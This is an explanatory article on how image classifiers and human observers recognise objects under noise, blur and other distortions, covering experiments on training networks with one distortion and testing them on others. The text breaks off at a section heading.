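# Above-human accuracy on familiar image distortions, near-chance accuracy on new ones: a gap in the evaluation of deep learning

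## Distorted images, classifiers and training distributions

Deep neural networks, the models behind most modern computer vision, can recognise objects in ordinary photographs about as accurately as people can. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on photographs with one kind of random pixel noise, and it recognised objects under that noise more accurately than people did. A network of the same design, trained on a different noise that looks much the same to people, scored at about chance on the same test. The best models of 2025 do better on many new distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, created six distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and the best models broadly matched or beat the best human observers.

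A distortion is a change that damages an image but leaves the object's class the same. For example, a noisy picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. A distortion's type is the kind of change, such as noise, blur or lower contrast, and its level is the strength of that change. Some researchers call distortions "corruptions".

### Classifiers, training and test sets

A computer holds a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. An image classifier is a function that takes the grid and returns one class from a fixed list. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) begins with about the smallest case there is, a 2×2 image (so four numbers) and three classes: cat, chicken and dog. For each class the classifier multiplies the four numbers by four weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. That makes twelve weights, three constants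 and three scores. A function named softmax turns the scores $o_1, o_2, o_3$ into positive numbers that sum to 1,

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)},$$

and the class with the largest of these probabilities is the output. A deep network puts many further layers between the pixels and the scores, and often has millions of weights, but its last step is the same.

Training is the search for good weights. People first label a large number of images with the correct class. For each image, the training program computes a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the labelled class. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives "dog" 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the images many times.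 The number of mistakes would be hard to minimize directly, as Kouw and Loog explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), because it stays flat under small changes to the classifier and then jumps, which gives the program no slope to follow.

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns of classifiers that store every training image with its label, which make no errors on the training set but do no better than random guessing on other images. Researchers therefore hold back a set of labelled images, the test set, and report accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Hardt also warns that researchers can overfit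 to a benchmark over time, and that the resulting scores are most misleading when people compare humans with machines.

Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce, which is 6.25% with 16 equally frequent classes and 0.1% with a thousand. A network that outputs "bottle" for every image in a balanced 16-class test also scores 6.25%, so chance-level accuracy does not mean that a network is guessing. An accuracy is "super-human" when it exceeds that of the human observers who took the test under the same distortion, and the term applies only to that condition.

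### What training controls

Behind any set of images stands some process that produced it: which objects people photographed, with what cameras and in what light, and whatever anyone did to the files afterwards. The mathematical name for that process is a distribution, $P$, over pairs of an image $x$ and its correct class $y$. A classifier $f$ has an expected error under $P$,

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x) \neq y\big],$$

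the probability that it gets a fresh image from that process wrong. Nobody can compute this number exactly, because nobody has all the images. What researchers can compute is $\hat{R}(f)$, the share of mistakes on $n$ images that they do have.

Under some conditions a small $\hat{R}$ on the training images guarantees a small $R_P$. Suppose the training program picks $f$ from a finite collection of $|\mathcal{H}|$ classifiers, using $n$ independent draws from $P$. Kouw and Loog give the following bound, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

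$$R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With a million candidate classifiers, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.03. A classifier that errs on 2% of its training images would then, with 95% probability, err on at most about 5% of new ones. Deep networks are too flexible for this kind of theory to explain their success. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the standard complexity measures "powerless" here, at least as straightforwardly applied. Confidence in deep networks rests instead on test sets, but a test set drawn from $P$, like the bound, is informative only about $P$.

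Let $Q$ be another process, such as one that adds a different noise to the same photographs. The inequality does not involve $Q$. Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs on every image that can come from $P$ and disagree on all the images that only $Q$ can produce. They have the same training loss and the same accuracy on any test set from $P$, but one might err on 5% of the images from $Q$ and the other on 95%. Training on $P$ gives no reason to prefer either, so which one it produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the details of the optimisation, none of which contains any information about $Q$.

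*Dive into Deep Learning* states that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions relate. In its example, the pictures stay the same but all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight, so no training set from before the switch could help. Distortions are a much easier case because they change which images occur but not the class of each image (up to the point where the distortion has wiped out the object). Statisticians call this covariate shift. It doesn't rule out a classifier that does well on both $P$ and $Q$, and Geirhos and colleagues take people's high accuracy across many distortions as a sign that good performance on all of them is possible in principle. Training on $P$ may still not find such a classifier.

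New test images are in-distribution if they come from the same process as the training images, including any distortion applied, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different process. Confusing the two can cause serious problems. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to look for that texture.

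### Four distortions and one grey pixel

The supplement to Geirhos and colleagues' paper gives exact procedures for distorting images, so a reader can trace how they change a single pixel, such as a light grey one with value 0.8 in a greyscale photograph.

Contrast reduction pulls every pixel towards middle grey:

$$\text{new} = c\cdot\text{old} + \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

At a contrast of 30% ($c = 0.3$), the pixel moves from 0.8 to $0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59$, and a dark pixel moves from 0.1 to 0.38. The gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.21, 30% of its original size, but the first pixel is still lighter than the second. At 1%, the lowest contrast in the experiments, the light pixel is at 0.503 and the whole photograph lies between 0.495 and 0.505.

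The recipe adds uniform noise to the 30% contrast version, where the pixel is at 0.59. It draws a separate random number for each pixel from $[-w, w]$, with every value equally likely. With $w = 0.2$, the pixel ends up between 0.39 and 0.79. Lowering the contrast first leaves room for the noise. All pixels start between 0.35 and 0.65, so noise up to $w = 0.35$ cannot push any of them past black or white. Stronger noise can, and the recipe clips any values that go past them to 0 or 1. It clipped 17.2% of pixels at $w = 0.6$ and 44.4% at $w = 0.9$, the highest level.

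Salt-and-pepper noise also starts from the pixel value of 0.59. With probability $p$, the pixel becomes pure black or pure white regardless of its former value, and otherwise it doesn't change. At $p = 35\%$, our pixel has a 65% chance of staying at 0.59. The levels of $p$ run up to 95%.

To a person, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise both look like grain over a washed-out photograph, but their pixel values have little in common. Uniform noise at $w = 0.2$ shifts practically every pixel by a modest amount and never produces a black or white one. Salt-and-pepper noise at 35% leaves most pixels untouched and turns the rest black or white. At these levels, an image made with one kind of noise is extremely unlikely to have come from the other. The strongest uniform noise does produce black and white pixels through clipping, but it scatters the others over nearly the entire range, while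 salt-and-pepper noise leaves them in their narrow band. The two classifiers that agree on everything from $P$ and disagree on $Q$ are therefore less contrived than they may have sounded.

Blur works on the full-contrast image and involves no randomness. Hendrycks and Dietterich, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), describe Gaussian blur as a weighted average of a pixel's neighbours in which farther pixels count for less. The level is the standard deviation of the weights, in pixels. At a standard deviation of 1, the pixel's own value makes up about 16% of the average. Our pixel would drop from 0.8 to about 0.30 if everything around it were dark grey at 0.2, but would not change if its surroundings were also at 0.8. At a standard deviation of 3, the pixel's share falls below 2%. The highest level was 40 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide,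 which leaves little more than broad patches of light and dark.

### ImageNet, its 16-class version and ImageNet-C

Nearly all the photographs in this research come from ImageNet, a collection that had grown to 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and sent queries in several languages to image search engines. Paid online workers then voted on whether each picture matched its category. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were correct. Researchers who say they trained "on ImageNet" usually mean the subset used in an annual competition. Since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking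 models during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private.

The thousand classes include 120 breeds of dog, which makes for an unfair contest with people. Most people would say "dog" and leave it there. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used the WordNet hierarchy to group a part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear, elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven, keyboard). This is 16-class-ImageNet, and its chance level is the 6.25% given above. It has about a fifth as many training images as the full set. A network with a thousand outputs can take the same test if someone adds up its probabilities for all the breeds and treats the sum as its probability for "dog". (Li and colleagues, who use a different list of 16 classes, average the probabilities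 instead, so that a class with many subclasses gets no head start.)

ImageNet-C keeps the thousand classes and distorts the pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 distortion types, each at five levels, to the validation images, which makes 75 damaged copies of every photograph. The types fall into four groups:

| Group | Distortion types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse (a colour version of salt-and-pepper) |
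| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The usual summary score adds up a model's errors over the five levels of each distortion type, divides by the errors of an older network, AlexNet, and averages over the 15 types. A lower score is better. The benchmark is meant to measure accuracy on distortions that are new to the model, so researchers should not train on the distortions it contains. A model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. The benchmark relies on researchers to follow this rule voluntarily.

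### One blurred photograph, two training sets

That condition made sense while nearly everyone trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly sharp. Other models train on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images from the web. When Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, they easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. A blurred photograph of a running dog therefore resembles images in the web-trained model's training data, but is closer to something new for the ImageNet model. Whether the photograph is in-distribution depends on which data the model was trained on. If the web-trained model does better on it, the reason may be better generalisation or just that it trained on similar images.

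For collections as large as ImageNet and LAION-400M, whether a distortion is familiar is a matter of degree. ImageNet's pictures also came from the web, and the workers who checked them were judging whether the object was there, so some blurred photographs presumably got through. Blur is easy to find in LAION-400M but far from universal, so a test set in which every picture is blurred is not a fair sample of it. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The distinction is clearest in experiments where researchers train a network from scratch and apply the distortions themselves, because they then know which ones the training images contained.

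## Laboratory measurements of human recognition under distortion

Researchers can choose what a network trains on, but human participants arrive with twenty or more years of visual experience, so researchers can control only the test. Claims of "super-human" accuracy compare networks with human accuracies from a small number of laboratory experiments, and how much those claims mean depends on how the experiments worked.

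### Twelve experiments with a 200-millisecond glance

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 trials in twelve experiments, each testing one distortion on three to six observers. Each observer sat in a dark chamber, with their chin on a rest, 123 cm from a monitor. A small square appeared for 300 ms to mark where to look, followed by the photograph for 200 ms and then a patch of random noise, called a mask, for 200 ms. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, one per class, and had to guess if unsure. No observer saw the same photograph twice within an experiment. Observers missed the deadline in 1.9% of trials, which counted as errors.

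In most experiments, each observer completed 1,280 trials, which took 47 minutes without breaks. Observers first practiced for about ten minutes to get used to the task and the positions of the icons. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on some of the same experiments, mentions that a wrong answer during practice set off a beep and lit up the correct icon. During the main trials, observers saw only their average score after each block.

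The networks in the comparison were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, three well-known designs whose developers had trained them on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The results varied a lot by distortion:

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | People compared with the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | removes the colour | about equal |
| Opponent colours | swaps colours for their opposites at the same brightness | about equal |
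| Low contrast | pulls all pixels towards grey | slightly better |
| Power equalisation | gives every photograph the same balance of coarse and fine detail | slightly better |
| Phase noise | randomly shifts the waves that make up the image | slightly better |
| Uniform noise | adds a random number to each pixel | clearly better |
| Low-pass filtering | blurs | clearly better |
| High-pass filtering | keeps fine edges and removes broad patches of light and dark | clearly better |
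| Rotation | turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | clearly better |
| Eidolons (three experiments) | scrambles the picture, somewhat like vision in the corner of the eye | clearly better |

With uniform noise of width 0.1, which is fairly mild, people were still right 75% of the time. In the 2017 report, VGG-16 fell from 90% without noise to 44% at that width, GoogLeNet from 82% to 34%, and the older AlexNet from 70% to 19%. The gap between people and networks was much smaller at low contrast. People, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94% at full contrast, and at 1% contrast people were down to chance while VGG-16 still got 17.5% right.

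If anything, the choice of photographs favoured the networks. The test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had very probably learned from the undistorted originals, which the observers had no particular reason to know. The pattern of errors also differed, with ResNet-152 answering "bottle" to almost every image under strong uniform noise while people still spread their answers over all 16 classes.

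*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) had already compared networks with people who had no time limit. Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people online to tell apart ten breeds of dog under blur or Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve, added to the pixels). The subjects first browsed 25 clean photographs of each breed, for a median of 11 minutes, and could look at them again during the test. On clean photographs they typically took six seconds and averaged 93%, excluding one person who scored 8%. Each test photograph appeared first at its strongest distortion and returned in milder versions until the subject got it right, after which all the remaining levels counted as correct. Lucky guesses could therefore raise scores, but Dodge and Karam applied the same rule to the networks. People were far more accurate than the networks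 under both distortions, even when the networks had received extra training on the distortion being tested.

In a later comparison, *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) tested twenty people and eight pretrained networks on photographs blended with noise in varying proportions. They measured how much of the blend had to be photograph for 50% accuracy. When the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, people needed about 26% photograph and the networks needed 54% on average. When the noise formed cloudy blotches, the figures were 32% and 45%. People therefore had more trouble with the blotches, while the networks had more trouble with the pixel noise, which is odd because averaging over neighbouring pixels should remove much of it.

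These three groups used different images, tasks and viewing conditions, so the human lead over networks trained on clean photographs is unlikely to be an artifact of one procedure.

### What "above human" means in these comparisons

The ranking reversed when Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on the distortions. Each specialised network beat the human observers on the distortion it was trained on, mostly by a wide margin. The human scores came from a handful of students who saw each image for a fifth of a second and had no training on the distortion.

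The small number of observers is probably the least serious problem with these measurements. Five students aged 20 to 28, including an author of the paper, took part in the uniform noise experiment. Each completed 160 trials per noise level, for a total of 800 per level. If their true accuracy was 75%, the sampling error on 800 independent trials would be about 1.5 percentage points, much smaller than the gaps in question. Five students can't show how much people differ from one another, but Jang and colleagues also trained a network on noisy images, and it beat all 20 of their observers.

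The difference in training matters more. A specialised network was trained a hundred times over on more than 200,000 photographs, with the same type of distortion as in the test, and was given the correct class each time. A person in the noise experiment saw 1,120 noisy photographs in the main trials and was never told which answers were right.

The 2018 paper has no human data on salt-and-pepper noise. Informal comparisons suggested to Geirhos and colleagues that people would do about as well as under uniform noise. That seems plausible, but it means that the contrast between people and networks on these two types of noise rested partly on visual inspection of the images.

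Geirhos and colleagues showed each image only briefly, followed by a mask, to reduce the influence of feedback in the brain as much as this kind of experiment can. In the networks they tested, signals travel once from the pixels to the answer, while the brain also has many connections that run from later visual areas back to earlier ones. With a longer look, people could use this feedback to go over the picture again. People need less than 200 ms to recognise an object in a standard photograph, so the time limit does not make the basic task impossible.

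There are good arguments against brief, masked presentation. Nobody can be sure that the mask shuts feedback out, and Geirhos and colleagues refer readers to a critique of the idea that fast recognition must be one-way. It is also doubtful that removing feedback makes humans and networks more alike. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that any feedback loop that runs for a limited time can be unrolled into a one-way network, with each pass through the loop becoming a further set of layers. A network with 50 or 152 layers may therefore do in one pass what the brain would do in several. Networks also have no viewing time, so there is no correct duration to set for human observers. Brief presentation also differs from everyday vision, where someone who can't make out a grainy picture can keep looking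 at it.

The human lead over pretrained networks is more impressive because people achieved it after only a glance, but the time limit also makes the lead of specialised networks over people less impressive, since nobody knows how much of it would remain if the observers had ten seconds. Dodge and Karam's subjects, who had more time, beat networks trained on the distortion, but the extra time may not be the reason, because those networks had only 25 training photographs per breed.

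### A lifetime of distorted input

People are arguably trained on distortions too, although this section has so far treated them as untrained. People see through rain, fog and dirty windows, in bad light and without their glasses, and Dodge and Karam acknowledge that their subjects had met noise and blur before the experiment. People's accuracy on distorted photographs may therefore come from familiarity with the distortions, as it does for the specialised networks, rather than from any special ability to generalise.

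Geirhos and colleagues reply that people have never been exposed to many of the exact manipulations in the experiments. They add that someone who sees a shower of confetti for the first time, at a carnival parade, still recognises what is behind it. The reply is strong for phase noise, eidolons and opponent colours, which hardly occur outside a laboratory. It is weaker for blur and low contrast, since fog lowers contrast and everyone's eyes are sometimes out of focus. The human advantage also does not correspond to familiarity. People were clearly ahead on blur, which is familiar, and on eidolons, which are not, but only slightly ahead on low contrast.

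This reply depends largely on the word "exact". People may never encounter uniform pixel noise in life, but they do see snowfall and film grain, and that experience might help. The difference between people and networks would still need explaining, because such experience can account for good performance in uniform noise only if experience with one distortion helps with another, and a network trained at length on salt-and-pepper noise got almost no such help.

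If robustness builds up through exposure, young children should have much less of it than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They turned the 2018 procedure into a game in which the child trained a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. Each photograph appeared for 300 ms, and the children had unlimited time to point to their answer on a printed sheet. One group of 48 children and three adults saw salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels, and another of 46 children and three adults saw eidolons.

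The youngest children, aged 4 to 6, recognised fewer objects than adults at every level of distortion, including on undistorted photographs. But as the noise increased, they lost about the same share of their initial accuracy as adults, and with eidolons they lost only a slightly larger share. Much of their deficit came from particular classes. On undistorted photographs they recognised 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%, but they recognised airplanes nearly as well as adults did. Children also tended to fail on the same noisy photographs as adults. Huber and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 0 if two observers share no more errors than their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. On distorted images it averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks.

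The share of initial accuracy that an observer keeps under distortion can overstate a poor observer's robustness. As Huber and colleagues note, someone who guesses at random loses no accuracy under noise. But the 4- to 6-year-olds performed far above chance, and they also had higher absolute accuracy than the ImageNet-trained networks on distorted images.

Huber and colleagues estimated how many images children have seen by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Young children make about 2.6 fixations a second, which comes to roughly 200 million by the age of five, assuming about 12 waking hours a day. The total is far lower if only a real change of scene counts as a new image. By the most generous count, 13- to 15-year-olds had seen 779 million images. The one network that matched them on distorted images, relative to the number of images it had seen, had processed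 7.2 billion.

These numbers make it hard to believe that people are robust just because they have seen so much, but they do not rule out a role for experience. A four-year-old has already had four years of it, and Huber and colleagues say that their method could not have worked with younger children. Evolution may have supplied some of the robustness before birth. Children also see the world continuously, partly control what they see, and touch and hear things as they look at them, so a child may learn more from one fixation than a network does from a photograph from the web.

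Huber and colleagues' study includes some human data on salt-and-pepper noise, and adults stayed far above chance even at the highest level, 35%. The data don't quite fill the gap in the 2018 paper, because the network tests went up to 95% noise and only three adults took part. The study also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to spare the children frustration.

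### Training people on noise

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to train the people. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained 20 adults to recognise objects in Gaussian noise over four sessions of about an hour each. Each of the 800 training pictures began as pure noise and slowly cleared. The participants stopped it as soon as they felt confident, chose one of 16 classes, marked the parts that had helped them, and got feedback. They were tested before and after training on new photographs, each shown for 200 ms, and could recognise objects in heavier noise after training than before.

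Jang and Tong then took six networks already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained them on noisy versions of the same 800 pictures. These networks tolerated more noise than the people had before their own training, but the difference was no longer significant once the people had trained. This suggests that some of the "super-human" margin comes from comparing trained networks with untrained people. However, six networks and 20 people are too few to show that the two groups are equal, and a network trained on millions of noisy examples might still tolerate more noise than trained people.

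The participants' learning was quite narrow. In a second experiment, 16 people trained only on animals and another 16 only on inanimate things such as jeeps and teapots, all in the same Gaussian noise. Everyone in the animal group improved on new pictures of animals, but the group did not improve on inanimate things. In the other group, 13 of 16 improved on inanimate things and the group did not improve on animals, although the statistical evidence for this contrast was weaker (p = 0.099). If people had learned to filter out the noise, they should have improved on both kinds of object. Jang and Tong infer that the early stages of adult vision were already well adapted to noise, and that the training taught people what particular kinds of object look like through it.

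No study seems to have directly tested whether such a gain carries over to a different kind of noise, which would be the closest human counterpart to the test that the specialised networks failed. Jang and Tong tried other distortions only on their networks. Their result for animals and teapots is consistent with either answer, since knowing what a bear looks like in bad conditions might help in any noise or only in noise with a similar texture. *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise* describes another experiment with practice in Gaussian noise, which also changed the patterns between sessions but kept the same type of noise.

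The closest evidence is on whether practice without noise helps people recognise images with noise. *Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli* reports that people who practised telling similar faces apart without noise became better at it with noise. It also cites work by Baeck and Op de Beeck in which practice with briefly shown, masked objects partly transferred to the same objects in noise. Human learning can therefore transfer from one kind of difficulty to another, at least for familiar material.

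Human perceptual learning, though, is often specific to what people practised. Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues (2024), in *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning*, mention a face task in which 105 practice trials produced an improvement that lasted at least a day but was specific to the practised faces. Varied training helps the learning transfer to new images. Baeck, Maes and colleagues (2016), in *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, found that people recognised a new picture of an object better if they had trained on four pictures of it instead of one. Adults are already robust when they arrive at the laboratory, but what they learn there in a few hours can be as narrow as what a network learns.

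### Making the comparison fair

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for studies that compare people with machines. Researchers should try to isolate the one property they are studying, make the conditions as equal as they can, and state the differences that remain. They should not conclude that a mechanism is necessary because it is sufficient, or assume that a finding holds beyond the setting they tested. They should also be wary of judging machines by what seems natural to a human. Funke and colleagues' main examples of conditions that nobody can fully equalise are viewing time and lifelong experience. They want accuracies reported and interpreted together with the presentation time, and they consider it unfair to compare how much a person and a network learn from a few examples, since the person's visual system has had years of prior training.

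Ullman and colleagues cropped and coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last small step reduced the share of people who named it correctly by 0.71, while the drop for computer models on the same pieces was only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that the models lacked features and processes critical to human recognition. But they had chosen the pieces based on where people fail. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search, choosing pieces based on a network's failures instead, the network also failed suddenly, but on different pieces. Its probability for the correct class fell by 0.99 in the last step.

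The 2018 experiments had some mismatches of this sort, but most were small. In the earlier half of the experiments, people saw the full photograph while the networks received only its central part. File compression also had a small effect, with accuracy 2.7 percentage points higher when three observers repeated the contrast experiment with uncompressed images. These mismatches cannot explain a 30-point gap under uniform noise. The differences in training and viewing time could matter much more for the super-human scores.

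Funke and colleagues also ran an experiment with line drawings instead of photographs. They trained a network to detect whether a drawing of black lines on grey contained a closed outline. It was right 99.95% of the time, against 88% for people, although the comparison was again imperfect because people chose between two drawings while the network classified one at a time. They then tested the network on altered drawings without retraining it. It still performed well with curved outlines or extra lines in the background, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different width or colour. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 91%.

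## Networks trained on one distortion and tested on others

The network in the line-drawing experiment had never trained on thick or coloured lines. An obvious remedy is to include the distortion in the training images, and several groups tried this with photographs before 2018. They mostly used fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on ordinary photographs is trained a little longer on distorted ones.

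### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) investigated why VGG-16 does badly on blurred photographs. The blur might remove too much information, the network's design might be unsuitable, or the network might have had too little training on blurred images. They fine-tuned it for only three passes through ImageNet's training images, with different kinds of blur applied. They imitated an out-of-focus lens by averaging each pixel over a disk, a moving object by averaging along a straight line, and a shaking camera by averaging along random curved paths. The table gives some of their results as top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

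| Fine-tuning images | Sharp | Mild defocus (radius 4) | Strong defocus (radius 8) | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and strong defocus | 91.0% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 87.8% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

A little training raised accuracy on strong defocus from 61% to 88%, so the main problem was lack of training. The original network reached 87% when a separate program first removed the blur, but that program took four minutes per image and had to be given the exact blur.

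The network trained only on strong defocus lost most of its ability to recognise sharp photographs and even got worse at mild defocus. Mixing sharp photographs into the training prevented nearly all of this damage and lowered accuracy on strong defocus by only half a percentage point.

Training on camera shake also improved accuracy on defocus and straight-line motion, and training on defocus improved accuracy on camera shake. But the networks trained on defocus and sharp images became slightly less accurate on straight-line motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because motion removes fine detail in one direction while defocus removes it in all directions.

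In *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) applied fairly mild motion blur, defocus and Gaussian noise together to each photograph. This raised AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet from 42.9% to 53.1%. Fine-tuning its first three layers on 50,000 damaged photographs lowered the error to 47.7%, recovering about half of the loss, and left the error on clean photographs at 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues tested their fine-tuned networks on the same kind of damage they had trained on, so the results don't show whether the improvement transfers to other distortions.

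In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) directly tested whether training on one distortion helps with another. They chose noise and blur as opposites, since noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. They fine-tuned one copy of VGG-16 on noise and another on blur, leaving half of the images clean in each case, and scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against distortion level. On Caltech101, a collection of photographs of common objects, fine-tuning on noise raised the score on noise from 0.58 to 0.79, but the score on blur only from 0.35 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on blur raised the score on blur from 0.35 to 0.71 and left the score on noise at 0.58.

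A single network trained on both distortions did nearly as well as the two specialists, scoring 0.80 on noise and 0.68 on blur. Dodge and Karam did slightly better (0.80 and 0.72) by keeping separate specialists and training a small extra network to weight them according to the image. This design is sensible if the engineer knows which distortions to expect, but it has no specialist for an unexpected one.

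None of these networks had beaten people at recognising distorted photographs. In the dog-breed comparison, training on the distortion had improved Dodge and Karam's networks but left them well below people. The early failures of transfer were also between distortions that look very different. It was still possible that more thorough training would produce a network as good as people, and that it would handle any distortion that looked much like the one it was trained on.

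### The 2018 experiment

Geirhos and colleagues tested both suppositions. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-152, and changed only its last layer, from 1,000 outputs to 16. They trained every network from scratch on 16-class-ImageNet, so the networks learned only from images the experimenters chose, without the earlier training on clean photographs that a fine-tuned network has had. (Their public data are in a folder named "fine-tuning", and Geirhos warns in *Generalisation humans DNNs* that this name may mislead.)

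The training program distorted each photograph during training, using a distortion type picked at random from that network's list and then a level picked at random from the eight or so used in the tests. It never combined two types, except that before adding either kind of noise it turned the photograph grey and lowered its contrast to 30%. Some classes had far more photographs than others, so the program weighted each photograph's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its class.

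Geirhos and colleagues trained twenty networks using nine kinds of image: clean colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise. They left out eidolons, which were too slow to generate for training. They divided the networks into three groups, labelled A, B and C.

The nine A networks each trained on one kind of image for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. The nine B networks each trained for 200 epochs. Eight of them trained half on uniform noise and half on one other kind of image, and the ninth trained only on uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues chose uniform noise for this group because it seemed to be among the hardest distortions for every network. The two C networks also trained for 200 epochs, one on everything except uniform noise and the other on everything except salt-and-pepper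 noise.

They then tested every network on all nine kinds of image, at an intermediate level of each distortion. These are the main results for the two kinds of noise:

| Trained on | Uniform noise (width 0.35) | Salt-and-pepper noise (20% of pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | 45.6% | no data |
| Uniform noise | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 89.6% |
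| Everything except uniform noise | 11.0% | (in training) |
| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | (in training) | 13.6% |

The network trained on uniform noise was almost 35 percentage points better than people at recognising objects in it. On salt-and-pepper noise, its accuracy was 6.2%, about the same as guessing (6.25%), even though the noise at the level tested left four out of five pixels unchanged.

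In the other direction, the salt-and-pepper network scored 10.2% on uniform noise, about four points above guessing. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this direction at the start of their paper and call the performance "chance level", which is only approximately right. The difference is minor next to the specialist's 80.3%, but it could reflect a small amount of transfer.

The levels for both kinds of noise include zero, so about one in eight training images for each of these two networks was a grey, low-contrast picture without noise. The uniform-noise network was also trained on images with many black and white pixels, because of clipping at the highest noise levels. These similarities were not enough to make the uniform-noise network useful on salt-and-pepper noise.

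The uniform-noise network also failed on clean colour photographs, with an accuracy of 8.1%. Its training had included noise-free images but none in colour or at full contrast, so the failure must have come from colour, contrast or both, rather than from the absence of noise. When clean colour photographs made up half of the training, accuracy on them rose to 97.9%. The network could now classify both clean and very noisy photographs, but its accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise was still 6.2%.

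The network trained on both kinds of noise did better on each than the corresponding specialist. Training on one kind of noise may have helped with the other, but the network also trained for twice as long. It trained on about as many images with uniform noise as the specialist did in its 100 epochs, plus an equal number with salt-and-pepper noise. The B network that spent all 200 epochs on uniform noise also did better than the one that spent 100, so Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement in the B group largely to longer training. The experiment cannot completely separate the two explanations.

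The C networks are the experiment's best test of whether variety in training helps. Each learned eight kinds of image at once and reached high accuracy on all of them, although each kind got only about 25 epochs of training. On the type of noise left out of their training, they scored 11.0% and 13.6%. The second score, for salt-and-pepper noise, is about twice that of the network trained only on uniform noise, so variety may have helped a little. But it is still more than 65 points below the score of a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise.

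### What the experiment rules out

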